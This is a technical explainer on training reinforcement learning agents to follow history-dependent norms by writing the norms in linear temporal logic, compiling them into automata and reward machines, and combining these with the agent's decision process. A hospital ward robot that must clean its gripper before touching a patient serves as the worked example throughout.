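# Training learning agents to follow norms that depend on history: reward machines and product automata

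## Norms that depend on history, and why an ordinary reward misses them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent receives a number (the reward) after each action and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do, and that the agent can break. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give examples from ethics, social life and law, such as the duties to help an injured person, stay in the right lane when not passing, and stop at a red light. They point out that learning agents put high reward above all else, and so quite often learn behaviour that violates human norms.

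Many norms can't be checked from the present moment alone. A robot may touch a patient if it has cleaned its gripper since entering the ward, but otherwise touching the patient is a breach of hygiene. Researchers write such norms in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A program can build an automaton from a temporal logic formula. The automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states that moves between them as events occur, and so records whatever matters to the norm. An automaton that also outputs a reward on each move is a reward machine. Pairing the automaton's state with the state of the agent's world gives a process called the product, in which ordinary learning methods work again.

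### How the agent learns

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and two functions that look only at the present:

p(s′ | s, a) and r(s, a)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action there. How the agent came to be in s makes no difference to either. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing, so that π(s) = a means "in state s, do a". Later rewards count for less than early ones: with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward r that arrives t steps from now is worth γᵗ · r today. The value of a state under a policy is the total the agent can expect from there on:

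V_π(s) = E( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ), starting in s and following π

An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) recalls that, with discounted rewards, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and picks one fixed action in each state.

The agent normally knows neither p nor r. Q-learning, the best-known method for this case, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the method corrects the entry:

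Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the entry. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) restate in *Reward Machines* the classic guarantee that the method converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

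### The ward robot

A robot works in a hospital ward with three places: the door, the disinfectant dispenser and the bed. Each episode (one run from start to finish) begins when the robot enters at the door. In one step it can move from any place to any other. At the dispenser it can also clean its gripper, and at the bed it can touch the patient. Touching the patient earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. No other action earns a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The norm is that after entering the ward, the robot must clean its gripper before touching a patient. Returning to the door counts as leaving and re-entering, so the requirement then starts over.

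Stating whether a run on the ward kept the norm takes three labels: *entered*, *cleaned* and *touched*. A label is a statement about a step that is either true or false. The labelling function outputs the labels that hold at each step, and the sequence of its outputs over a run is the trace. Only one event happens per step, so at most one label holds at a time, and none holds when the robot merely moves to the dispenser or the bed. Toro Icarte and colleagues let labels depend on the state, the action and the resulting state. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, label only states but add the action itself to the trace, since norms often require or forbid an action whatever its result.

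In the clean run, the robot goes to the dispenser, cleans, goes to the bed and touches the patient. It receives the reward of 10 on its fourth action, so the reward's discounted value at the door is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. In the dirty run, the robot goes straight to the bed and touches the patient, and the discounted value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that learns from this reward alone will skip the dispenser.

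This is unsurprising, since nothing in the reward concerns hygiene. But a designer who tries to add hygiene to the reward can't tell the two runs apart, because just before the touch the robot is at the bed in both, and the MDP has a single state for that. Touching should earn the full reward only in the clean run, where it is the best action. In the dirty run, the best action is to go back to the dispenser. But r(bed, touch) is one number and π(bed) is one action, so neither can differ between the two runs.

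Changing the reward for touching the patient does not help. If touching earns any positive amount x, the dirty run is worth 0.9x and the clean run 0.729x, so the robot prefers the dirty run. If x is zero or negative, it has no reason to touch the patient at all. A penalty for moving directly from door to bed does not help either. Any penalty above 0.9 makes the robot go by way of the dispenser, but it walks past without cleaning, because that route is worth 8.1 and the clean run only 7.29. A bonus b for cleaning also fails. It makes the clean run worth 0.9b + 7.29, which exceeds the dirty run's 9 once b is above 1.9. But a robot that stays at the dispenser and cleans forever collects 9b, which is more than the clean run is worth once b is above 0.9. Any bonus large enough to bring the robot to the dispenser therefore makes it stay there and never treat the patient.

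No combination of fines and bonuses fixes this. Suppose a policy sees only the robot's place, though it may choose actions at random. For the robot ever to touch the patient with a clean gripper, the policy must sometimes clean at the dispenser, sometimes leave the dispenser for the bed, and sometimes touch the patient at the bed. Because the policy makes each choice without regard to what came before, there is some chance that the robot reaches the dispenser, leaves without cleaning, and touches the patient with a dirty gripper. So no policy that sees only the place can both treat the patient and always keep the norm, and no reward on place and action can lead a learner to one.

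The robot's next position depends only on its current position and its action, as the MDP assumes, and only the norm depends on history. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, base a learning algorithm on this separation. They also observe that designers who force a task with several ordered sub-goals into an ordinary reward often end up with brittle or misleading signals, such as the cleaning bonus.

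### Three kinds of duty

The duty in the ward begins at one event and lapses at another. The event that starts a duty is its trigger. Its deadline is the event by which the agent must have met the duty, or until which the agent must keep meeting it. People who check business processes against regulations have sorted duties by what must happen between the trigger and the deadline. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, illustrates the three main kinds with clauses from the Australian telecommunications consumer code of 2012.

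| Kind of duty | Broken when | Clause in the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once (punctual) | the required thing does not happen in the very step of the trigger | acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone |
| Maintained until a deadline (maintenance) | the required condition fails at any step while the duty is in force | take no credit-management action over a disputed sum while the complaint about it is open |
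| Achieved before a deadline (achievement) | the deadline passes and the required thing has not happened even once | acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days |

An at-once duty requires no memory if its trigger is visible in the current state. For example, a fine for failing to acknowledge the customer at the counter is an ordinary reward that depends only on the current state and action. Maintenance and achievement duties can require memory, because the agent's current surroundings may not show whether the duty is in force.

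The ward norm fits both patterns. As a maintenance duty, it forbids touching from entry until the robot has cleaned. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), a paper on modelling norms in temporal logic, reports the argument that prohibitions in general suit this form. As an achievement duty, the norm requires cleaning, with the touch as the deadline. Because the robot never cleans and touches in the same step, exactly the same traces violate the norm under both readings.

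Definitions differ on runs in which the deadline never comes. Suppose the robot enters, stands by the bed and does nothing until a step limit ends the episode. In *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021), an achievement duty is satisfied only if the required thing occurs, so this robot has broken its duty to clean. In the formalisation by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, the duty fails only if the deadline arrives first, so the robot has kept it. Their reading is surely right for hygiene, since an idle robot endangers nobody with its gripper, but it might be wrong for a duty to report an injury.

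Two more of Governatori's distinctions matter when writing a norm down exactly. The first is whether doing the required thing early counts. A report on a movement of currency may have to reach the authorities before the movement takes place, whereas a supplier cannot acknowledge a complaint it has not yet received. The ward norm does not allow early compliance, so a gripper that the robot cleaned in the corridor does not count. The second is whether a duty persists after it is violated. A supplier that misses the two-day limit must still acknowledge the complaint and may also owe a penalty. For a learning agent, this distinction affects how often to apply a penalty for what is, in a sense, one failure. Governatori also separates obligations from other constraints on a process because violating an obligation does not stop the process. For example, the process continues after the dirty robot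 touches the patient.

### Rewards for histories

Planning researchers met the problem well before anyone applied it to norms. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, considered a robot that delivers coffee. Its designers want to reward a delivery only if someone asked for coffee beforehand, perhaps within the last few steps, and to withhold the reward for coffee that nobody ordered. The state in which coffee has just arrived is the same in both cases. Their solution was to change what the reward function takes as its input. In place of r(s, a) they put

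R(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ)

a reward for the whole sequence of states so far, and left the states, actions and transition probabilities as they were. They named the result a decision process with non-Markovian reward; later authors write "non-Markovian reward decision process", or NMRDP. In the ward such a reward could pay 10 for a touch if the robot has cleaned since it last entered, and nothing for a touch otherwise.

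When rewards depend on history, nobody can list them one by one, because there are infinitely many histories. A policy must also map histories to actions. The standard methods of calculation no longer work, and neither does Q-learning if it runs on the plain states. In the ward, the Q-learning table has one entry for touching at the bed. Touching with a clean gripper pushes that entry towards 10, and touching with a dirty one pushes it towards 0. If the robot arrives clean half the time, the entry hovers around 5, which is wrong in both cases.

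Both known remedies add the missing part of the past to the state. A designer can do this by hand. For the ward, one extra variable, "has cleaned since entering", is enough. It turns three states into six, and the best policy over those six can send the robot from the dispenser to the bed only after it has cleaned. This is harder for larger tasks. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party and has no record of who received what. With only its own reward, it will just learn to bring one item to anybody by the shortest path. Their specification requires exactly one drink and one snack for each guest, and no alcohol for minors. Each guest then has at least four possible records (drink or none, snack or none), and ten guests have over a million between them. De Giacomo and colleagues judge it "virtually impossible" to devise such memory by hand except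 in very simple cases.

The alternative is to write the condition as a formula and let an algorithm determine what to remember. Bacchus and colleagues did this with a logic of the past, because they held that an agent should be rewarded for what has actually happened. One of their examples gives a reward whenever Q holds now and P held two steps ago. P and Q are the only facts, so the original process has four states. The expanded process has twelve. Where Q is true, it must record whether P held one and two steps back, which gives four versions of each of the two states. Where Q is false, no reward is due and only P one step back can still matter, so each state needs two versions. Storing complete histories instead would take a number of states that grows exponentially with the length of the run. Some conditions still require many states, since any construction needs 2ⁿ different memories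 to reward P having held n steps ago.

Newer work implements the same idea differently. De Giacomo and colleagues compile formulas into automata. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, derive monitors that give graded rather than all-or-nothing rewards. The method requires only a labelling function.

Besides size, another reason to derive the memory from a formula is that someone who knows the norm can review the formula without having seen the learning code. When a designer adds memory by hand, the norm is spread over the choice of variables, the code that updates them and the reward values. If the designer forgets to reset "has cleaned since entering" when the robot goes back to the door, the robot can clean once, leave, return and touch a patient, and the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody watches it happen. A formula can contain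 the same mistake, but it is then in one line, which anyone can test against the trace *entered, cleaned, entered, touched* before training starts. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that because someone has to program a reward, there is little reason to treat it as a black box, though they are interested in faster learning rather than oversight. Neufeld and colleagues do address oversight in their 2026 paper, citing transparency and auditability as reasons why many consider explicit, formal constraints an important goal for autonomous systems.

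However, reading the formula does not show whether the labels are correct. If the dispenser is empty but the sensor still reports *cleaned*, the trace satisfies the formula even though the gripper is dirty. The same paper acknowledges that a ready-made labelling function would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggests that another technique, such as object detection from images, could provide one.

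## Writing the norm as a formula and compiling it into an automaton

Researchers usually use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, to write norms about the order of events. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace from a given step onwards. The simplest formula is a single label, such as *touched*. The signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine formulas as in ordinary logic. A few temporal operators refer to later steps in the trace.

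| Operator | Written | True at a step when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| next | X a | a is true at the following step |
| until | a U b | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that |
| eventually | F a | a is true now or at some later step |
| always | G a | a is true now and at every later step |
| release | b R a | a is true up to and including the step where b first becomes true, or throughout if b never does |

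Next and until are enough to define the other temporal operators. F a (eventually a) is true U a, G a (always a) is ¬F ¬a, and b R a (b releases a) is ¬(¬b U ¬a).

LTL formulas describe infinite traces. LTLf, the version for finite traces, has the same operators and suits the ward robot because its episodes end. The last step of a finite trace has no successor, so X a is false there for every formula a.

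### Compliance and violation formulas

The compliance formula of a norm is true of exactly the traces that keep the norm, and the violation formula is its negation. Neufeld and colleagues (2024) give both formulas for the three kinds of duty.

| Kind of duty | Compliance formula | Violation formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | G(trigger → done) | F(trigger ∧ ¬done) |
| Maintained until a deadline | G(trigger → (deadline R kept)) | F(trigger ∧ (¬deadline U ¬kept)) |
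| Achieved before a deadline | G(trigger → (done R ¬deadline)) | F(trigger ∧ (¬done U deadline)) |

An achievement duty is thus violated when, at some point, the trigger occurs and the required thing stays undone until the deadline arrives. In the ward the trigger is *entered*, the required thing is *cleaned* and the deadline is *touched*:

F(entered ∧ (¬cleaned U touched))

The maintenance reading, with ¬touched as the condition to keep and *cleaned* as the deadline, gives exactly the same line.

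Writing a norm as a formula also settles cases that its wording often leaves open. In a U b, a need not hold in the step where b arrives, so a supplier that acknowledges a complaint in the same step as the deadline is too late. If the regulator accepts that acknowledgement, the last part of the violation formula should be (¬done U (deadline ∧ ¬done)).

The choice between until and release determines whether a robot that has entered must eventually clean. G(entered → (cleaned R ¬touched)) forbids touching for as long as the robot has not cleaned, so a robot that idles by the bed satisfies it. G(entered → (¬touched U cleaned)) also requires that the cleaning eventually happen, so the idle robot violates it. The disagreement over idle robots in the previous section is about which of these two operators the norm should use.

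### Why no formula is itself an obligation

An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, points out that obligations, permissions and prohibitions are not statements that can be true or false. They describe what is right or acceptable, whereas an LTL formula describes what happens. Governatori's *Thou Shalt is not You Will* explains the problem this creates for the obvious translation of "p is obligatory" as G p, "always p". In most logics of obligation, something is permitted if there is no obligation to the contrary. So if "obligatory" becomes "always", then "permitted" becomes "eventually", and a permission to collect data becomes a prediction that somebody will collect it.

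Governatori illustrated the problem with a fictional privacy act. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying the information before anyone accesses it excuses the collection. It also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them held that collecting the medical information was illegal. But his LTL version of the act classed the company as compliant. One of its formulas was "if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information", and since the company had collected personal information, that formula no longer restricted the collection of medical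 information.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, answered that the fault lay in the translation. They left obligations and permissions out of the formulas and described the runs instead. Let C stand for a court order, A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it and D for collecting medical information. The violating runs are then those that satisfy

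F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Another formula describes the fully compliant runs, and a third describes the runs in which destruction makes up for every illegal collection. Every possible run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. The company's run satisfies the one for violations, which matches the lawyers' judgment.

Governatori had conceded that only one particular formalisation fails. He still objected that people must first work out which runs break the law, after which the formulas add little. He is right about the work people must do, but that is no reason to avoid using the formulas to train an agent, which has not done that reasoning.

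Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni proved in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no LTL operator can represent obligation. Suppose a formula O were true of exactly the traces that comply with "p is obligatory when q", and its negation ¬O expressed "p is not obligatory when q". O is then true of any compliant trace. But the absence of an obligation is a permission, which no trace can violate, so the same trace also complies with ¬O. Both O and ¬O would have to be true of it, which is impossible.

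The proof assumes that one formula must both state that a duty exists and sort the traces. Sorting alone is not a problem, and G(q → p) does it for a duty without a deadline. Neufeld and colleagues also automated part of the work that Governatori assigned to people. Their algorithm runs a theorem prover for a logic of obligations on every possible set of labels. It collects the sets in which some duty is in force and unfulfilled, and outputs a formula that forbids them all. The number of sets doubles with each label, so ten labels require 1,024 runs of the prover. The method also covers only duties that can be settled in a single step.

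### One formula for each norm

Many norms come with a back-up: a duty that applies only once the agent has broken another. Suppose that the ward episode continued after a touch, and that a robot which has touched a patient with a dirty gripper had to call a nurse. Write d for the dirty touch and c for the call. A designer might join the two norms:

G ¬d ∧ G(d → F c)

A trace without a dirty touch satisfies both halves, because the condition in the right-hand half never arises. A trace with a dirty touch fails the left-hand half, and so the whole formula, whether or not the robot calls a nurse. The joint formula is therefore true of exactly the same traces as G ¬d alone. The back-up has no effect, and an agent that learns from this formula has no reason to call anyone. Joining two norms that no trace can satisfy together is worse, because the resulting formula is false of every trace and cannot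 be used to tell the most careful run from the most careless.

The remedy is to give each norm its own violation formula and automaton. In their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues trained a simulated merchant to gather wood and ore and sell them at a market, on a map with areas where bandits attack. One norm forbade entering a dangerous area. A back-up norm required the merchant to give up its goods instead of fighting if it was attacked there. The two violation formulas were F(at danger) and F(at danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), each with a separate penalty. When the map forced the merchant through one dangerous area, it gave up its goods. When it could avoid a second one, it went around, although the route through offered more to collect.

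The designer has a similar choice with exceptions. If the robot may touch an unclean patient or his bedside alarm in an emergency, the designer can write the exception into the norm, as F(entered ∧ (¬cleaned U (touched ∧ ¬emergency))). The 2022 paper acknowledges that this becomes tedious with many exceptions. The 2024 paper instead gives the exception a separate formula, with a reward that cancels the penalty.

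### Compiling the ward norm

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a set of final states and a transition function, which gives the next state for each state and each set of labels. For every LTLf formula there is an automaton that ends in a final state on exactly the traces of which the formula is true. A program can build it by working out, after each step, what would still have to happen for the formula to come out true. Two equivalences separate the present step from the rest of the trace:

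a U b = b ∨ (a ∧ X(a U b))

F a = a ∨ X F a

Call the whole violation formula W and its inner part D:

W = F(entered ∧ D), D = ¬cleaned U touched

The remainder, the formula that still has to come true, starts as W. It stays W if the robot does not enter. If the robot enters, the remainder becomes D ∨ W, because either D must come true from the next step on or W must come true through a later entry. A touch then makes D true, and the formula is true whatever follows. Cleaning makes D false, which leaves W again. Any other step leaves the remainder at D ∨ W.

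No further remainders appear, so the automaton has three states: W is "no duty pending", D ∨ W is "duty pending", and "true" is "violated", the only final state.

| State | No label | *entered* | *cleaned* | *touched* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No duty pending (start) | no duty pending | duty pending | no duty pending | no duty pending |
| Duty pending | duty pending | duty pending | no duty pending | violated |
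| Violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

In the ward at most one label holds per step, so these four columns cover every case. A translation program without this constraint also fills in transitions for combinations of labels. For instance, it sends "duty pending" to "violated" when *cleaned* and *touched* hold together, because the formula requires cleaning strictly before the touch.

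In the clean run, the automaton goes to "duty pending" on entry, returns to "no duty pending" at the dispenser, and stays there when the robot touches the patient. In the dirty run, it goes from "duty pending" to "violated". It also reaches "violated" on *entered, cleaned, entered, touched*, the trace that exposes a forgotten reset.

Finite and infinite traces need different automata because the same formula can mean different things on each. On an infinite trace, G F cleaned ("always eventually cleaned") requires an endless series of cleanings. On a finite trace, it requires only that the robot clean in the last step, because every earlier step then has a cleaning ahead of it. An automaton for finite traces accepts or rejects based on the state in which it stops. An infinite trace has no final state, so its automaton must accept based on which states recur forever, which complicates learning.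 The difference is harmless for the violation formulas in the table above, because a violation is complete after finitely many steps. It matters for a duty with no deadline, such as G(injured → F reported), because the report may still come as long as the run continues.

### Choices and mistakes

The trigger is easy to get wrong. "A robot in the ward must clean before touching a patient" sounds like the ward norm, and a designer might write it with a label *in ward* that holds throughout the visit:

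F(in ward ∧ (¬cleaned U touched))

After the robot cleans, it is still in the ward at the next step, so the duty returns at once. Even the touch itself satisfies the formula, since at that step *in ward* and *touched* hold together. Every touch in the ward is then a violation, and a robot that faces a heavy penalty learns never to treat anybody. The trigger has to be the event of entering. If the sensors report only *in ward*, the formula can look for the change:

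F(¬in ward ∧ X(in ward ∧ (¬cleaned U touched)))

This version misses a run that begins inside the ward, so the designer must add a clause for the opening step.

Leaving out the trigger causes the opposite error. The formula ¬cleaned U touched, evaluated once, at the start of the run, counts a cleaning in the corridor as enough, and a single cleaning covers every later visit. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) describes this as a general problem with deadline norms, where an action of the right type can satisfy the norm even though the agent took it before the norm came into force.

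A formula also does not track which event a duty belongs to. If two customers complain and the supplier acknowledges one, the label *acknowledged* discharges both duties in the achievement formula. Distinguishing the complaints requires separate labels for each one.

Some norms are about actions, and checking them with labels on states alone can give the wrong result. In the 2022 paper's driving examples, the basic algorithm flags every state in which the agent is at a red light, even if the agent is about to stop, because the state does not show the agent stopping. It also passes every state in which the agent is driving, even if the agent takes a drink there. The same problem arises in the ward, because the robot is at the bed both before and after a touch. The 2024 paper adds the chosen action to the trace, and *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld,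 Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) attaches labels to pairs of state and action. The 2026 paper by Neufeld and colleagues, on larger environments, labels only states, so a norm about an action works only if the next state shows that the agent took it.

### From automaton to reward machine

The automaton gives verdicts, and a learning agent needs numbers. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine, for a set of labels, world states S and actions A, as

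⟨U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the start state, and T is a set of terminal states outside U. The function δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state when the machine is in u and the labels σ hold. The function δᵣ(u) gives the reward function on triples (s, a, s′) that applies while the machine is in u. In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is a number.

To turn the ward automaton into a simple reward machine, a designer has to attach a penalty weight w to the violation. (Whether to punish violations or reward compliance is a separate choice, and this machine punishes.) Subtracting w at every step the automaton spends in "violated" would penalize the robot for the rest of the run however well it behaved, because the automaton never leaves that state. According to the 2024 paper, the merchant would then have had no reason to avoid the second dangerous area, because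 it would have been punished either way. Making the violation a terminal state, which ends the episode, is also a poor fit, because norms regulate processes that continue after a breach.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton in their 2025 paper. When a step would lead to the final state, the agent pays the penalty and the automaton goes elsewhere: to its start state for at-once and achievement duties, and back to the state it was in for maintenance duties. Although the two readings of the ward norm share one formula, the reset makes them different machines. Under the achievement reading, a dirty touch cancels the duty, and the robot can touch further patients with the same dirty gripper at no cost until it re-enters. Under the maintenance reading, the duty stays pending and each dirty touch costs w. In the ward example the touch ends the episode, so the difference never shows,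 but for hygiene in a real ward the maintenance reading is plainly the right one. It gives this machine, with two states and no terminal ones:

| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No duty pending (start) | *entered* | duty pending | 0 |
| No duty pending | any other, or none | no duty pending | 0 |
| Duty pending | *cleaned* | no duty pending | 0 |
| Duty pending | *touched* | duty pending | −w |
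| Duty pending | any other, or none | duty pending | 0 |

A reward machine with a single state can express any ordinary reward, but no reward machine can count without bound, because it has finitely many states. A reward machine can express "Clean after every fifth patient", which only requires counting to five, but not "Never touch more patients in total than the number of times you have cleaned". Reward machines can still express more than LTLf. For example, a two-state machine can require a report on every second entry to the ward, which no LTLf formula can express.

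### Size and tools

In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This is because each state is an "and/or" combination of the formula's temporal parts, as in the ward calculation, and n parts have up to 2^(2ⁿ) combinations that differ in meaning. The ward formula has two temporal parts, D and W, so its automaton could have had 16 states, but it has three.

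Some formulas do cause this growth. Suppose n labels encode a room number in binary, so that there are 2ⁿ rooms, and a porter robot must not end its run with a delivery to a room that staff closed earlier. An LTLf formula can state the violation with one short clause per binary digit, comparing the digit at the closing with the digit at the last step. The automaton, however, must record which rooms staff have closed so far. Three digits give eight rooms and 256 possible sets of closed rooms, and five digits give over four billion sets.

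The automata for common norms are small because a duty with one trigger and one deadline needs only a record of whether it is pending. Each label can stand for an arbitrarily complicated condition, provided the condition depends only on the current step. If the formula itself counts the steps to a deadline, the automaton needs about one state per step. At one step a minute, the supplier's two working days of eight hours would take about 960 states, so a clock that emits a *time up* label is better. Compiling each norm into its own automaton also reduces the number of states at this stage. A single formula for ten independent duties can require over a thousand states to record which are pending, whereas ten separate automata have about thirty states in total. However, the combinations of pending duties reappear when the automata run alongside the agent's world.

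Existing tools can translate the formula automatically. LTLf2DFA converts LTLf formulas into input for MONA, a long-established program for logic on finite sequences that builds minimal automata. Lydia implements a method that De Giacomo and Favorito published in 2021, which translates the parts of a formula separately and then combines the results. Spot and Owl are the usual choices for infinite traces. A designer can check these tools' output against a few short traces with known verdicts, as with the ward automaton above.

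### Reward machines from plain English

Writing the formula is the part that still needs a person who understands both the norm and the logic, though language models can now attempt it or write the machine directly. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to write reward machines. The model read English descriptions of all the tasks in a simulated environment, wrote a list of labels, and then wrote a reward machine for each task. It was prompted to split a task into independent parts and write a small machine for each, and a program then combined these machines.

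The test covered twelve tasks, with ten attempts at each, in three environments (a grid of coloured shapes, a robot arm with a drawer and a window, and a 3D room of boxes and balls). A machine counted as correct if it accepted the same minimal label sequences, up to 15 steps long, as an expert's machine. The model succeeded in 114 of 120 attempts. The six failures were malformed machines, such as ones with two different moves for the same input. With the expert's labels, the model succeeded in all 120. Small separate machines were evidently easier to get right than one machine for the whole task. When asked for a single machine, the model succeeded in only 87 attempts, even with the expert's labels, and it failed every attempt at three robot-arm tasks in which the sub-goals can come in any order.

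Parac and colleagues also used the model to read labels from images and trained agents on the resulting rewards. Success rates ranged from 95% to 100% on the grid, 53% to 98% with the robot arm, and 56% to 93% in the 3D room. On every task the agents beat three methods that had no reward machine. Two of the tasks include a prohibition and so come closest to norms. Agents that had to visit three objects in order while avoiding triangles succeeded 95% of the time. Those that had to collect three balls without picking up a box succeeded 56% of the time, and perfect labels raised that only to 58%.

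All these agents trained on the expert's machines, so the success rates do not measure how well an agent does with a machine the model wrote. The tasks are also simpler than most norms. None has an exception, a back-up duty or a duty that depends on an event that may never happen, so the results do not show whether the model would have written "enters the ward" or "is in the ward".

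## Combining the automaton with the agent's decision process

The automaton records whether a duty is pending, but the ward robot chooses its actions based only on its location. The product gives the robot both pieces of information, because each product state pairs a state of the world with a state of the automaton.

To define it, take an MDP with states S, actions A, transition probabilities p and rewards r, a labelling function L, and a simple reward machine with states U, transition function δᵤ and rewards δᵣ. The product has the same actions A. Its states are the pairs ⟨s, u⟩ with s from S and u from U, and its transition probabilities and rewards are

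p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = r(s, a) + δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

In each step, the environment changes state with the same probabilities as before. The labelling function gives the labels for that step, which determine the machine's next state. The machine is deterministic, so each s′ goes with exactly one u′. The reward is the agent's own reward plus the machine's output. The transition probabilities and reward depend only on the current pair, the action and the outcome, so the product is an ordinary MDP. With several norms, the state has one component per machine, ⟨s, u₁, …, uₘ⟩, and the reward includes the sum of the machines' outputs.

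### The ward robot's nine pairs

Suppose the three-state ward automaton outputs −5 when it moves into "violated" and 0 otherwise. Three places and three automaton states make nine pairs, and the robot can reach six of them.

| Place | Automaton state | How the robot gets there | Best action | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| door | duty pending | at the start, or by returning to the door | go to the dispenser | 7.29 |
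| dispenser | duty pending | by arriving with a dirty gripper | clean | 8.1 |
| dispenser | no duty pending | by cleaning | go to the bed | 9 |
| bed | duty pending | by arriving with a dirty gripper | go to the dispenser | 7.29 |
| bed | no duty pending | by arriving after cleaning | touch the patient | 10 |
| bed | violated | by touching with a dirty gripper | none, the episode is over | 0 |

The robot never reaches "door, no duty pending", because every arrival at the door is an entry and starts the duty. It also never reaches "door, violated" or "dispenser, violated", because the touch ends the episode. If episodes continued after a touch, the last two pairs would be reachable.

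Working backwards from the touch gives the values. Touching with a clean gripper earns 10, so being at the dispenser with a clean gripper is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and being there with a dirty one is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A robot at the bed with its duty pending can touch at once for 10 − 5 = 5, or go back to the dispenser for 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so it goes back.

In the original MDP, the robot had one state for being at the bed, so its policy chose one action there. The product splits this state into "bed, no duty pending" and "bed, duty pending", which have different best actions. Q-learning also keeps a separate entry for touching in each state, so clean touches no longer raise the estimate for dirty touches.

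### Why the best policy for pairs is the best policy overall

The designer wanted a reward for whole histories, and the best policy for such a reward might in principle depend on everything that has happened so far. Bacchus and colleagues proved that a suitable MDP with enlarged states loses nothing. Their result has three conditions:

- Every state of the world has one starting version, which stands for an empty history.
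- If the world can move from s to s′ with probability p under some action, then every version of s leads under that action to exactly one version of s′, also with probability p.
- A run that begins in a starting version earns the same reward at each step as the matching history.

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) showed in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* that the product of the agent's decision process with the automata of temporal formulas meets all three conditions. They used LDLf, an extension of LTLf that can also express patterns such as "every second entry".

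The argument is short. The automaton is deterministic, so a history s₀, s₁, …, sₙ with its actions leads it to exactly one state uₙ. Each history therefore matches exactly one run of the product. The two have the same probability, because each step of the product copies its probability from the world. They also earn the same rewards, because the automaton is in a final state exactly when the formula is true of the trace so far. Now take any policy π′ for pairs and define a policy for histories by

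π(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) = π′(⟨sₙ, uₙ⟩)

Both policies produce the same runs with the same probabilities, so they have the same value. In the other direction, an agent in the product can follow any policy for histories by ignoring the automaton. Because the product is an MDP, no policy that depends on the past has a higher value than the best policy that depends only on the current state. So an optimal policy for pairs has at least as high a value as any policy for histories.

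The same reasoning applies to any deterministic reward machine, including the version that resets after a violation. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues therefore define the product without first setting up a process with history-based rewards.

The result concerns total reward and does not guarantee that the robot follows the norm. With a penalty of 1 instead of 5, the dirty run is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the clean run is still worth 7.29, so the optimal policy of the product breaks the norm in every episode. The result also assumes that the labels are correct, because a false *cleaned* from the sensor moves the robot into the wrong pair.

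This approach also assumes that something tracks the automaton state after training, when the robot is at work. Bacchus and colleagues note that the agent need not store its history, since it can update the extended state by observing each new state of the world. For the ward robot, this takes little computation, just one lookup in the automaton's transition table per step. But the automaton state must not be lost. If the robot's controller restarts while the robot stands at the bed with a dirty gripper, and the automaton begins again in its start state, "no duty pending", the policy will have the robot touch the patient. The automaton will register no violation, because it has no record of the entry. Restarting in "duty pending" would be safer, though the robot would occasionally clean its gripper unnecessarily.

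Definitions also differ on when the automaton reads a label. In Brafman and colleagues' product, it reads the label of the state the agent is leaving, and in De Giacomo and colleagues' product, it reads the label of the state the agent arrives in. Either works, but in the arrival version the automaton has to read the opening *entered* before the robot's first action. Otherwise the robot starts the episode with no duty pending, and the dirty run goes unpenalized.

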